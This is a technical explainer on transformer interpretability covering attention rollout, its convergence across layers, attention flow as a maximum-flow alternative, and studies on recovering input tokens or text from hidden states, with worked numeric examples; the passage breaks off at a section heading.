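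In the first three layers, a token was always the largest contributor to its own vector. By layer 6, some other token contributed more in 18 percent of cases, and in the last two layers this rose to 30 percent. But at the last layer, the linear map failed to recover the input token in only about 7 percent of cases. If the tokens in the test sets were typical, then for at least about 23 percent of all tokens, the map recovered the token even though another token contributed more to its vector.

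In the last layer, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs had more influence on their own vectors than determiners, prepositions and pronouns had on theirs. Most of the remaining influence came from nearby words, although distant words contributed more in the deeper layers. The CLS token was an exception, drawing most on the tokens around the first separator, where one passage ends and the next begins.

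*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) extends the method to single attention heads. It takes gradients of a head's output, first with respect to the vectors that enter the layer and then with respect to the original input tokens. The first gradients show what the head does with the vectors it receives, and the second also include the mixing in all the layers below.

These shares measure only the size of each set of derivatives, not their directions. Two tokens with equal shares are easier to tell apart if they change the vector in unrelated directions than if they change it in the same direction. A token's share can therefore be a poor guide to whether a readout will recover it.

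### How a small share can still identify a token

Suppose that every deep vector in a text is one tenth its own input embedding and nine tenths a context vector *c* that all positions share:

$$e_i = 0.1\,x_i + 0.9\,c$$

To keep the arithmetic short, give each vector only three numbers. Let the embedding of "key" be (1, 0, 0), that of "cabinets" (0, 1, 0), and the shared context (0, 0.6, 0.8). The deep vectors are then

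$$e_{\text{key}} = (0.1,\ 0.54,\ 0.72) \qquad e_{\text{cabinets}} = (0,\ 0.64,\ 0.72)$$

The deep vectors at "key" and "cabinets" are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. An untrained lookup returns "cabinets" at both positions, so it gets "key" wrong. The deep vector at "key" has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the embedding of "cabinets" and 0.11 with that of "key", because the shared context happens to resemble "cabinets".

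Now remove the part of each vector that lies along the context, by subtracting $(e_i \cdot c)\,c$. This leaves

$$(0.1,\ 0,\ 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0,\ 0.064,\ -0.048)$$

The first vector points in exactly the same direction as "key". The second has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "cabinets" and 0 with "key". Both lookups now succeed, although each token still makes up only a tenth of its original vector. The small size of what remains doesn't matter because cosine similarity ignores length.

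Removing the context in this way is a linear operation, so a learned linear map could do it. Real text is harder because the context differs between positions and texts, while the map stays the same. A single map can work only if the context varies mostly in directions that don't encode the token's identity. The 93 percent suggests that this is largely true of BERT, though the map may also get some help from tokens that the model predicts from context. If the context in the example also varied by 0.2 along the first axis between positions, this variation would be larger than the 0.1 that marks "key", and the projection would not help.

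### When a simple readout fails

Other studies have found tokens that a simple readout can't recover. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on vectors from two left-to-right models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. The probes predict from a vector the token at the same position or a nearby one. This test is harder than the one on BERT because the probes choose from the model's entire list of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens.

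The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", where they could no longer recover that token or the ones just before it. The same happened at the end of words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Other positions showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues call the drop erasure, and suggest that the early layers replace the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

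But a linear probe can fail even when the information is still there. If the vector now represents "northeastern" as a unit, one could still work out that the last piece was "astern" from how the model splits the word. A probe trained mostly on other tokens may not have learned this connection.

Untrained lookups are even weaker evidence, because the results for BERT show that they can fail badly while a learned map still succeeds. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) lists the tokens closest to one position's vector in each layer and finds that from layer 8 on these tokens no longer help to interpret the vector.

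Even so, information that is hard to read out may be hard for later layers to use. *TIDE* (2026) proposes a transformer that supplies token identity to every layer, whereas a standard transformer supplies it only at the input.

### Whether different texts can produce the same vector

Information is lost only if different inputs lead to the same vector, since no readout could then tell them apart. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that left-to-right transformers are injective with probability 1, meaning that two different texts give different final-layer vectors at their last positions.

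The proof considers how the vectors depend on the model's weights. For two different texts *s* and *s′*, let *h* be the squared distance between their last-position vectors *r* when the weights are θ:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

All the parts of the model are real-analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes exponentials and polynomials. So *h* is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two texts different vectors rules out the first case. If the texts first differ at some early position, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that position, which makes the vectors differ.

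The probability that random initial weights make the two vectors equal is therefore zero. A limited vocabulary and text length allow only finitely many texts, so the probability that even one pair of texts has equal vectors is also zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps, because a training step can't turn a set of possible weights with nonzero volume into one with zero volume.

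One can still build exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover encoders, so it doesn't apply to BERT or the verb model that Abnar and Zuidema trained.

To test the result, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two equal in any model or layer. The vectors also did not get closer together with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two grew from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.620 in the last.

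They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact text from the vectors at all positions of one layer. With a causal mask, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt tries tokens there until one reproduces the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. Gradients help it choose which tokens to try first. SipIt recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

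Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, the cause is not missing information. This follows from the theorem if the model calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their numbers. Knowing that an inverse exists also doesn't guarantee being able to find it.

### Practical limits on recovering the text

Rounding can make two different vectors equal. If the closest pair of vectors in a set is a distance *m* apart, they all stay distinct as long as rounding moves each by less than *m*/2. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested whether vectors stay distinct in models from the Llama and Qwen families, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. No two vectors were equal at full precision or after rounding to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs became equal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

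In the worked example, rounding every number to the nearest half also turns both deep vectors into (0, 0.5, 0.5), so no readout can then distinguish "key" from "cabinets". Rounding erases a small share more easily than a large one, even when the small share is perfectly readable at full precision.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no equal vectors in models with 4-bit weights. This doesn't contradict von Strauss's result, because they rounded the model's weights and von Strauss rounded the vectors. Noise can also prevent recovery. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a model that exactly recovered 94 percent of GPT-2 inputs from clean vectors, but none from vectors with added noise designed to hide the inputs.

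The search for the right token can fail too. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover 10-token GPT-2 prompts from the last-layer vectors at all positions. Their method first finds an embedding that reproduces the observed vector as closely as possible, without requiring it to belong to a real token, and then tests the nearest real tokens. It exactly recovered 66.9 percent of prompts when it tested up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5 percent with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps.

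Most errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These have many close neighbours among the embeddings, so a slight inaccuracy in the search leads to the wrong token. Names and technical terms were easier to recover. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered all of the first 100 prompts, so the errors came from the search method rather than from missing information.

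Recovering the input tokens is much harder with only one vector. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct a whole text from the final-layer vector at its last position. The table lists the percentage of tokens the decoders recovered.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
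| Llama 3.1 1B | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

The results for 512 tokens are barely better than the 4.7 percent that Badger got from a small untrained transformer. A small transformer trained to predict the next token reached 5.0 percent, while one trained to reproduce its input reached 33.5 percent. So a single vector can hold much more recoverable text than ordinary language models store in it. Badger argues that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training on that task does little to make a model store the whole text in one vector.

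These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem. The vectors of different texts can all be distinct even if no decoder can learn to invert them with a realistic amount of computing. Badger limited computing to about 96 hours on one older graphics processor, and a larger budget might recover more. The task is also far harder than Brunner and colleagues' task of recovering only the token at the vector's own position.

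### Which kind of loss rollout addresses

Attention rollout estimates each input token's share of a deep vector, assuming that token identities combine linearly from layer to layer in proportion to the attention weights. It doesn't test whether a readout can recover the token from that vector, and Abnar and Zuidema state that they are not trying to make deep vectors more identifiable.

The best support for rollout in the work of Brunner and colleagues is therefore the mixing they measured with Hidden Token Attribution. The identifiability test is less relevant because, even if a lookup recovered every input token from its last-layer vector, most of each vector's content could still come from other words.

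Injectivity can't replace a trace either, because it doesn't show which tokens a vector mainly draws on. In a left-to-right model, the theorem implies that the last vector determines every earlier token, whether that token supplied half of the vector or a millionth of it. This matters a great deal for privacy, since anyone who stores a model's vectors may in effect be storing the user's text.

Hidden Token Attribution is a better comparison for rollout, because both divide the influence on a deep vector among the input tokens. Its gradients also reflect the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the normalization, which rollout leaves out. If the two methods give a token different shares, one of these components may have strengthened or weakened the token's contribution in a way that the attention weights don't capture.

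## Computing attention rollout

Attention rollout requires one forward pass of the model on a text and no gradients. The user saves the attention matrix of every layer, averages each one with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the results. Each row of the product is a rollout profile, which assigns each input token a share of one deep-layer vector.

### One layer as a matrix

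Abnar and Zuidema write $V_l$ for the table of vectors at layer *l*, with one row per position, and *W* for the attention matrix that acts on them. (These are the model's full vectors, not the value vectors inside a head.) Suppose that attention simply averages the incoming vectors and that the residual connection then adds the old vectors back. The next layer's vectors are

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)V_l$$

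The identity matrix *I* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it leaves the vectors unchanged, which is what the residual connection does. The rows of *W* and the rows of *I* each sum to 1, so the rows of *W* + *I* sum to 2. Halving the matrix turns its rows back into shares:

$$A = 0.5W + 0.5I$$

A position that gives itself a weight of 0.1 in the raw attention matrix has a weight of 0.55 on itself in *A*. Every position keeps at least half of its old content in every layer. This half comes from the row sums, not from measuring the model. Using it means assuming that the old vector and the output of attention are equally important, and other mixing weights are possible.

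### Multiplying the layers

Each layer's matrix acts on the output of the layer below, so the matrix for the whole model is a product with the top layer on the left:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

With two layers, the share of input token *j* in the top vector at position *i* is

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{m} (A_2)_{im} (A_1)_{mj}$$

Here *m* is the position that the content passed through on its way up. In *attention flow*, a blog post about the method, Abnar (2020) treats each weight as the proportion of information that gets through one link. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the proportion that gets through the whole path, and adding up all the paths from token *j* to position *i* gives the total. In a six-layer model reading six tokens, 7,776 paths connect each input token to each top position, and matrix multiplication adds them up without listing each one.

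### A worked example

This example uses a two-layer model and the three tokens "key", "cabinets" and CLS, in that order. The first matrix below is the raw attention of layer 1, and the second is that matrix averaged with the identity matrix.

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.10 & 0.10 \\ 0.20 & 0.70 & 0.10 \\ 0.40 & 0.05 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

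Layer 2 has uniform attention, so every raw weight is 1/3. After averaging with the identity matrix, CLS has a weight of 2/3 on itself and 1/6 on each of the other two positions. Content from "key" can reach the top CLS vector by three paths:

| Position passed through after layer 1 | Weight of the path |
|---|---|
| "key" | 1/6 × 0.80 = 0.133 |
| "cabinets" | 1/6 × 0.20 = 0.033 |
| CLS | 2/3 × 0.40 = 0.267 |

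The total for "key" is 0.433. The same calculation for the other tokens completes the rollout profile of CLS, with 0.167 for "cabinets" and 0.400 for CLS itself. Its raw attention in layer 2, by contrast, is one third to each token. The 0.400 is the share of the CLS token's own input embedding, which doesn't represent any word of the text. Leaving it out and rescaling gives "key" 72 percent and "cabinets" 28 percent.

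The order of multiplication matters. Putting layer 1 on the left by mistake gives (0.367, 0.192, 0.442), which also sums to 1 and looks just as plausible. A small example like this one is a good test of new code.

PyHealth, a software library for models of health data, computes rollout by averaging the heads, averaging the result with the identity matrix, multiplying the layers from the bottom up and reading off the CLS row. Its interface accepts a target class but doesn't use it, because rollout has no way to take one into account. The trace for "the key to the cabinets" is the same whether the user wants to know why the model preferred "singular" or which words supported "plural". For this reason, a demonstration on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, shows rollout next to a gradient-weighted version that separates contributions to positive and negative sentiment.

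### What the product leaves out

Rollout models only attention's averaging and the residual connection around it. It omits the value matrices, the output matrix that follows the heads, layer normalization and the feed-forward layers. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions and advise caution in interpreting the scores.

An exact formula for a simpler network shows what goes missing. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, use a decomposition by Dong and colleagues for a network of attention layers alone. Its output is a sum over all the ways of choosing one head per layer:

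$$\sum_{h_1, \dots, h_L} \left(P^L_{h_L} \cdots P^1_{h_1}\right) X \left(M^1_{h_1} \cdots M^L_{h_L}\right)$$

*X* is the table of input vectors, *P* is the attention matrix of a head, and *M* combines the head's value matrix with its part of the output matrix. The left bracket determines which positions the content comes from, and the right bracket determines how that content is transformed. Rollout keeps only the left bracket.

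The matrices that rollout discards can shrink a token's contribution to almost nothing or reverse its sign. If one path adds a token's content to a vector and another path subtracts it, the two contributions cancel in the model, but rollout adds them together because its weights are never negative.

Averaging the heads gives the same weight to every combination of one head per layer. The attention part of the six-layer verb model, with eight heads per layer, has 262,144 such combinations. Many of them may carry little information. For instance, a head in layer 2 may read only certain directions of the vectors, and a head in layer 1 may write nothing in those directions.

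*There is More to Attention* (2025) objects that heads with flat attention dilute the strong signals of selective ones, and proposes keeping the heads separate. Its method retains only weights well above a head's average, and gives more influence to heads with a high maximum when combining them. The resulting map looks better than rollout's on an example image, but this is weak evidence that the method traces information more accurately.

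Treating the heads as separate through all the layers ignores the later parts of each layer, which mix the heads' outputs. As a compromise for studying a single head, Abnar and Zuidema suggest multiplying that head's attention matrix in the layer of interest by the ordinary rollout, with combined heads, of all the layers below. This shows which input tokens the head draws on without assuming that it received input only from heads with the same number in the layers below.

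Software doesn't always use the original settings. By default, the rollout function in PnPXAI, a library of explanation methods, takes the minimum over the heads and discards 90 percent of the attention values. Taking the minimum keeps only links that every head uses, and the rows of the resulting matrix sum to less than 1 unless the code rescales them. Two published maps labelled "attention rollout" may therefore come from different calculations, so comparing them requires knowing how the code combined the heads and whether it discarded any weights.

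### Time and memory

Abnar and Zuidema give the time complexity of rollout as O(*d*·*n*²) for *d* layers and *n* tokens, which is right for a single row. To compute the CLS row, one starts with that row of the top matrix and multiplies it by each lower matrix in turn. Each step multiplies *n* numbers by an *n* × *n* matrix, which takes *n*² multiplications. The full rollout matrix has *n* rows, so ordinary matrix multiplication takes *n*³ multiplications per layer. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, one row takes about 3 million multiplications and the full matrix about 1.6 billion.

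A graphics processor can do either quickly, but memory is often the tighter limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 134 megabytes for a single head's attention matrix over 8,192 tokens at 16 bits per number. A layer with 32 heads would need 4.3 gigabytes, so storing every head of a 32-layer model would take nearly 140 gigabytes. Averaging the heads as soon as each layer has run reduces this to about 4.3 gigabytes for the whole model.

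Computing only one row starts at the top layer, which the model computes last, so the user must first store all these averages. Multiplying from the bottom up takes more arithmetic but lets the user discard each layer's matrix after using it. It also produces the rows for all positions, which are needed to check whether the trace is specific to CLS.

### Why rollout looks distinct where raw attention is flat

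Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout patterns became more distinctive in the higher layers of their verb model, where raw attention was almost uniform. The distinct patterns come from the layers below, since multiplying by a uniform attention matrix can't add any preference for one token over another.

Abnar describes how this works for "the key to the cabinets". In layer 1, the position of the missing verb attends mostly to "key". In layer 3, CLS attends mostly to the verb's position. The last layer's attention is nearly uniform, but by then CLS has already received information from "key" through the verb's position, and rollout retains that link.

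When the upper layers are exactly uniform, a simple formula gives the result. Let *U* be the matrix in which every entry is 1/*n*. Averaging twice over all positions gives the same result as averaging once, so $U^2 = U$, and multiplying *k* uniform layers together gives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}U\right)^k = 2^{-k} I + (1 - 2^{-k})\,U$$

If *R* is the rollout of all the layers below, the rollout after *k* uniform layers is therefore

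$$R_k = 2^{-k} R + (1 - 2^{-k})\,UR$$

Every row of *UR* is the same and contains the column averages of *R*, so each position's new profile is a mixture of its own earlier profile and the average profile of all positions. Each further uniform layer halves the weight of that earlier profile.

In the example, the column averages after layer 1 are 0.467 for "key", 0.283 for "cabinets" and 0.250 for CLS. The table shows how the profiles of CLS and "cabinets" approach these averages.

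| Uniform layers above layer 1 | Profile of CLS | Profile of "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400, 0.050, 0.550 | 0.200, 0.700, 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.433, 0.167, 0.400 | 0.333, 0.492, 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.450, 0.225, 0.325 | 0.400, 0.388, 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.465, 0.276, 0.259 | 0.458, 0.296, 0.245 |
| Limit | 0.467, 0.283, 0.250 | 0.467, 0.283, 0.250 |

With five uniform layers, the profiles of CLS and "cabinets" are nearly the same. Both still favour "key", so a plot of the CLS row looks informative, though it now shows little that is specific to CLS.

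In a rollout matrix, the input tokens can have very different shares even when all positions have the same profile. If the top three layers of the verb model were exactly uniform, only one eighth of the final CLS profile would come from the CLS profile at layer 3. The other seven eighths would come from the average of all positions' profiles at that layer.

The result also depends on where the uniform layers are. If the bottom *k* layers are uniform and *T* is the rollout of the layers above them, the whole product is $2^{-k}T + (1 - 2^{-k})U$. As *k* grows, the profile approaches 1/*n* for every token, however selective the upper layers are. Uniform layers at the bottom therefore remove the differences between input tokens as well as making the positions alike, which is all that uniform layers at the top do. This is relevant to BERT, whose broadest heads are in the first layer.

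### How fast the rows converge in general

The rows of a rollout matrix usually become more alike with depth, even when attention is uneven. Lapenna and colleagues cite classical results showing that products of matrices whose rows sum to 1 approach rank 1 exponentially fast as the number of factors grows, if the matrices mix the positions strongly enough. When the columns of every matrix also sum to 1, the rows of the product approach a uniform distribution. They can therefore approach an uneven distribution only if some tokens receive more total attention than others in at least one layer.

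*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) uses the same kind of convergence deliberately. It applies a single head's attention matrix repeatedly until, under certain conditions, the result converges to one vector, which it uses to rank the tokens. Rollout multiplies a different matrix at each layer, so its common profile depends on the whole sequence of layers.

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far the rows are from being identical. For a matrix *P* with rows $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

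$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| P_{ij} - P_{kj} \right|$$

This coefficient is the total variation distance between the two most different rows. It is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if some two rows give weight to no common token. For $A_1$ in the example, "cabinets" and CLS have the most different rows, and the coefficient is 0.65. One uniform layer halves it to 0.325, and five reduce it to 0.02.

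The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, combine this with a bound for a single layer:

$$\kappa\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(I + W)\right) \le \frac{1 + \kappa(W)}{2}$$

If all positions have the same attention row, κ(*W*) is 0 and the layer at least halves the remaining differences. If two positions attend to entirely different tokens, κ(*W*) is 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction. Depth alone therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, but convergence does follow if κ(*W*) stays below some fixed number less than 1 in every layer.

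They also prove that the coefficient of a single layer, after averaging with the identity matrix, is at least (*n* − 2)/(2(*n* − 1)), which is close to one half for long inputs. For such inputs, the layer-by-layer bound therefore can't guarantee much more than a halving per layer, although the actual product may shrink faster.

Another theorem in the same paper shows that the rows converge to their average, *v*, which is the column sums divided by *n*. The absolute differences between any row of the rollout matrix and *v*, summed over all tokens, total at most 2κ. For example, if κ is 0.01, every position's profile is within 0.02 of the average. The theorem doesn't establish whether *v* is uniform, since rows can be identical without being uniform.

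### Convergence in tabular transformers

Biccari and colleagues tested this on transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, such as albumin and glucose. Each measurement is one token. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers, three for each depth, on data from 12,744 people, and averaged the rollout matrices over the people in the test set. The table compares the measured coefficients with $2^{-L}$, the value for *L* layers in which all positions have the same attention row. R² is the share of the variation in age that the model explains.

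| Layers | Measured coefficient | $2^{-L}$ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.698 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

The coefficient fell by a factor of more than 100,000 between 3 and 20 layers, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. This convergence may still affect the trace.

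The measured values are always less than twice $2^{-L}$, so the differences between positions shrink at nearly the rate that the residual weight of one half would produce if attention were identical at all positions. Most of the convergence in these models seems to come from how rollout treats the residual connection, combined with attention rows that are similar on average. Averaging over people may exaggerate the convergence, because the coefficient of an average can't exceed the average coefficient and may be well below it.

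The common profile was less uniform in trained models than in randomly initialized ones. The absolute differences from uniform, summed over all 72 tokens, were about 0.15 for trained models and 0.018 for randomly initialized ones. The trained profiles were still fairly even, since moving about 7.5 percent of the weight would make them uniform. Their distance from uniform stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 at every depth, so additional layers made the positions more alike without making the profile more selective.

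Biccari and colleagues compared the profile with scores from GradientExplainer to find out whether the highly ranked measurements mattered for the predictions. GradientExplainer uses gradients to estimate how much each input moves a prediction away from a reference level. On average, the two rankings shared 50 to 78 percent of their top six measurements, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance. But over all 72 measurements, the rank correlation was close to zero at every depth.

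Noise probably doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because the rollout rankings were fairly reproducible. Rankings from models trained from different random starting weights correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80. Rollout seems to capture something stable that, apart from a few top-ranked measurements, is mostly unrelated to a measurement's effect on the predicted age. These numbers may not hold for other models, since the data came from a single group of people and the overlap at the top depends on the choice of six as the cutoff.

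A theorem by Biccari and colleagues about a much simpler model helps explain how the two scores could differ. The model's output is a weighted sum of the input values after a fixed rollout matrix mixes them, plus a bounded error, and its inputs are independent with mean zero. In this model, an input's importance is at most a constant times its column sum times its average size, plus a term for the error. A token with a small share therefore can't be very important if the error is small, but a token with a large share can still be unimportant, because the output weights may cancel its effect. In a real transformer, the error includes everything that rollout leaves out, so even a token with a small share may be important.

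### Convergence of the trace is not convergence of the vectors

In pretrained image models, the rows also converge, though more slowly. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed rollout for 512 images in three sizes of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images. The coefficient of the averaged rollout was 0.093 for the small model and 0.075 for the medium one, both with 12 layers, and 0.0022 for the large one, with 24. The tabular transformers reached 0.00076 with 11 layers. Attention in DINOv2 differs much more from position to position, so each layer removes less of the difference between the rows.

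Rola points out that the large DINOv2's patch vectors work well for tasks such as estimating the depth of each pixel, which would be impossible if the vectors were interchangeable. Yet they would be almost identical if rollout described the whole computation. Whatever keeps them different must be in the parts that rollout omits, or in the residual connection, which DINOv2 combines with attention using learned factors instead of rollout's one half.

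In BERT too, near-identical rollout rows are no evidence that the vectors have lost their tokens' identity. In a 12-layer model, the path that follows the residual connection all the way up has a weight of $2^{-12}$, or about 0.02 percent, so with flat attention, rollout would give a position's own token little more than an equal share. Brunner and colleagues measured a far larger share, 10.7 percent, with gradients, and their linear map could still recover most tokens. The comparison is rough because BERT's attention isn't flat and the gradients include other parts of the model.

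### How to detect convergence

The quickest way to check for convergence is to compare the CLS profile with the average of all the rows. If they are nearly the same, the trace describes the text as a whole and not CLS in particular. On a heat map of the full rollout matrix, convergence appears as vertical stripes, because each input token has the same shade in every row. These stripes aren't visible in a plot of the CLS row alone.

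Computing the Dobrushin coefficient after each layer shows where the convergence happens. It's best to compute it from the rollout matrix itself, because multiplying the bounds for the separate layers can greatly overestimate it. For DINOv2, Rola found that this product was 5 to 30 times too large.

The excess came from multiplying the coefficients and from averaging over images, not from the bounds for the separate layers. Rola proves that the single-layer bound is exact if and only if, in at least one of the pairs of positions whose attention rows differ most, each position attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. In the example, "cabinets" gives CLS a weight of 0.2 while CLS gives itself only 0.1, so the bound for layer 1 is 0.70 and the true coefficient is 0.65. Among the image patches in DINOv2, the condition failed in only 10 of 24,576 combinations of image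 and layer.

Several details of the measurement can change the result:

- **Averaging over inputs.** Attention averaged over many images is smoother than the attention for any one of them. In the medium DINOv2, the averaged attention matrices had coefficients of 0.19 to 0.78, depending on the layer, but the median for individual images ranged from 0.43 to 0.94. A user who wants to interpret the trace of one text should compute the coefficient for that text.
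- **Unusual tokens.** The coefficient depends only on the two most different rows, so a single odd token can keep it high after all the others have converged. In about half of DINOv2's layers, the token with the most effect was CLS or a register, an extra token that doesn't represent any part of the image. Leaving it out lowered the coefficient of the averaged attention by up to 0.16. Reporting the median distance between rows as well would show whether the coefficient is typical.
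- **Numerical precision.** Single precision has about seven significant digits, too few to measure very small differences between rows reliably. Rola converts the attention matrices to double precision before calculating anything.
- **The causal mask.** In a left-to-right model, the first position can attend only to itself, so the coefficient largely reflects how much the other positions attend to the first few tokens.

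Running the same calculation on an untrained copy of the model also helps. An untrained model's rows may converge too, so a small coefficient alone doesn't show that training produced the pattern. A difference between the two models' common profiles is better evidence of an effect of training, though it doesn't show that the highly ranked tokens affect the output.

### What a converged trace can still show

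The common profile still ranks the input tokens by how much the model's attention draws on them overall. It is the natural quantity to compute in models that average all their final vectors before making a prediction, as those of Biccari and colleagues do, because the average row is exactly the rollout profile of the averaged vector. It is less useful in a model that classifies from CLS alone, because the user wants to know what that particular vector contains.

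To recover the differences between positions, one can stop the product at the last layer with selective attention. If the *k* layers above it are exactly uniform, nothing is lost, because the formula can be reversed:

$$R = UR_k + 2^k (R_k - UR_k)$$

In the example with five uniform layers, the share of "key" in the CLS profile is only about 0.002 below the average of 0.467. Multiplying this difference by 32 gives 0.067, and subtracting that from the average gives the original 0.400. With real attention, which is only nearly uniform, reading the earlier rollout directly is simpler and avoids magnifying rounding errors. But that rollout describes the vectors at the earlier layer, so the user has to assume that the layers above don't change much.

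Another option is to group the paths by how many times they pass through attention, as Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) do in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*. At each layer, information can go through either attention or the residual connection, so there are $2^N$ paths through *N* layers. The first-order term covers all paths with a single attention step and is the average of the raw attention matrices over all layers.

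With a mixing weight of one half, routes with *k* attention steps make up $\binom{N}{k}/2^N$ of the rollout. In a 24-layer model, a typical route has about 12 attention steps, and routes with three or fewer make up 0.014 percent of the total. Any position-specific or text-specific pattern in these short routes is invisible in the full product.

Liang and colleagues found that rollout looked much the same for different texts in current language models, because almost all the weight went to a few unimportant tokens, called attention sinks. The low-order terms still differed between texts. To measure this, they trained an image classifier on maps from several language models to recognize which text had produced each map, then tested it on maps from a model left out of the training. For Qwen2-1.5B, it identified the text from 27.9 percent of the rollout maps, 52.6 percent of the first-order maps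 and 76.5 percent of the third-order maps. A second model could predict the grammatical links between words from the low-order terms.

These results show that the short routes contain information about the text that the full rollout obscures, but not that these are the routes the model relies on. A deep model may need many attention steps to reach its answer, and a trace restricted to three steps would miss whatever the longer routes contribute.

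## Computing attention flow, the maximum-flow alternative

Attention flow uses the same matrices as rollout but treats each weight as a limit on how much information can pass, rather than the share that does. Abnar and Zuidema proposed both methods. In most layers of their verb model, flow agreed with blank-out and gradient influence at least as well as rollout did.

### Capacities and maximum flow

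A flow network is a set of nodes connected by one-way edges, like junctions connected by pipes. Each edge has a capacity, which is the most it can carry. One node is the source and another is the target. A flow assigns an amount $f_{uv}$ to the edge from *u* to *v*, subject to two rules:

$$f_{uv} \le c_{uv} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_u f_{uv} = \sum_w f_{vw}$$

The first rule is that the flow along each edge cannot exceed its capacity $c_{uv}$. The second, called conservation, is that the flow into each node $v$ equals the flow out of it, except at the source and the target. The maximum flow is the largest total flow from source to target that satisfies both rules.

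For a transformer, the network has one node for each position at each layer, including the input. Edges run from each node to the nodes in the layer below, and their capacities are the entries of 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*, the attention matrix averaged with the identity. The source is the deep node of interest, and the target is one input token. The token's score is the maximum flow from source to target, which has to be calculated separately for each token.

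A path of three edges, each with weight 0.5, contributes the product of its weights, 0.125, in rollout, but can carry its smallest weight, 0.5, in attention flow. Flow can't add up all the paths as rollout does, because paths that share an edge have to share its capacity.

### The example of "key" and "cabinets"

In the earlier two-layer example, three paths lead from the top CLS vector to the input token "key". No two of them share an edge, so adding the smallest edge capacity from each path gives the maximum flow.

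| Position passed through after layer 1 | Capacities | Rollout: product | Flow: smaller capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 1/6 and 0.80 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| "cabinets" | 1/6 and 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| CLS | 2/3 and 0.40 | 0.267 | 0.400 |
| Total | | 0.433 | 0.733 |

The maximum flow is 0.317 for "cabinets" and 0.750 for the CLS token's own embedding. The three scores sum to 1.8, so they aren't shares. Each calculation starts with all the capacities unused, so the same capacity can count towards several tokens. Dividing by 1.8 gives 0.407 for "key", 0.176 for "cabinets" and 0.417 for CLS. Flow ranks CLS slightly above "key", while rollout ranks "key" first.

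A token's flow score, before normalization, is never lower than its rollout share. The amounts that rollout sends towards a token obey both the capacity and conservation rules, so they are one possible flow, and the maximum flow must be at least as large.

With a third layer, paths can share edges, so adding up their narrowest capacities can overstate the maximum flow. If another uniform layer is added on top, nine paths lead from CLS to "key", and their narrowest capacities add up to 1.73. But the capacities of the edges leaving the top CLS node sum to 1, so the maximum flow is 1.

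### Why flow spreads credit over several tokens

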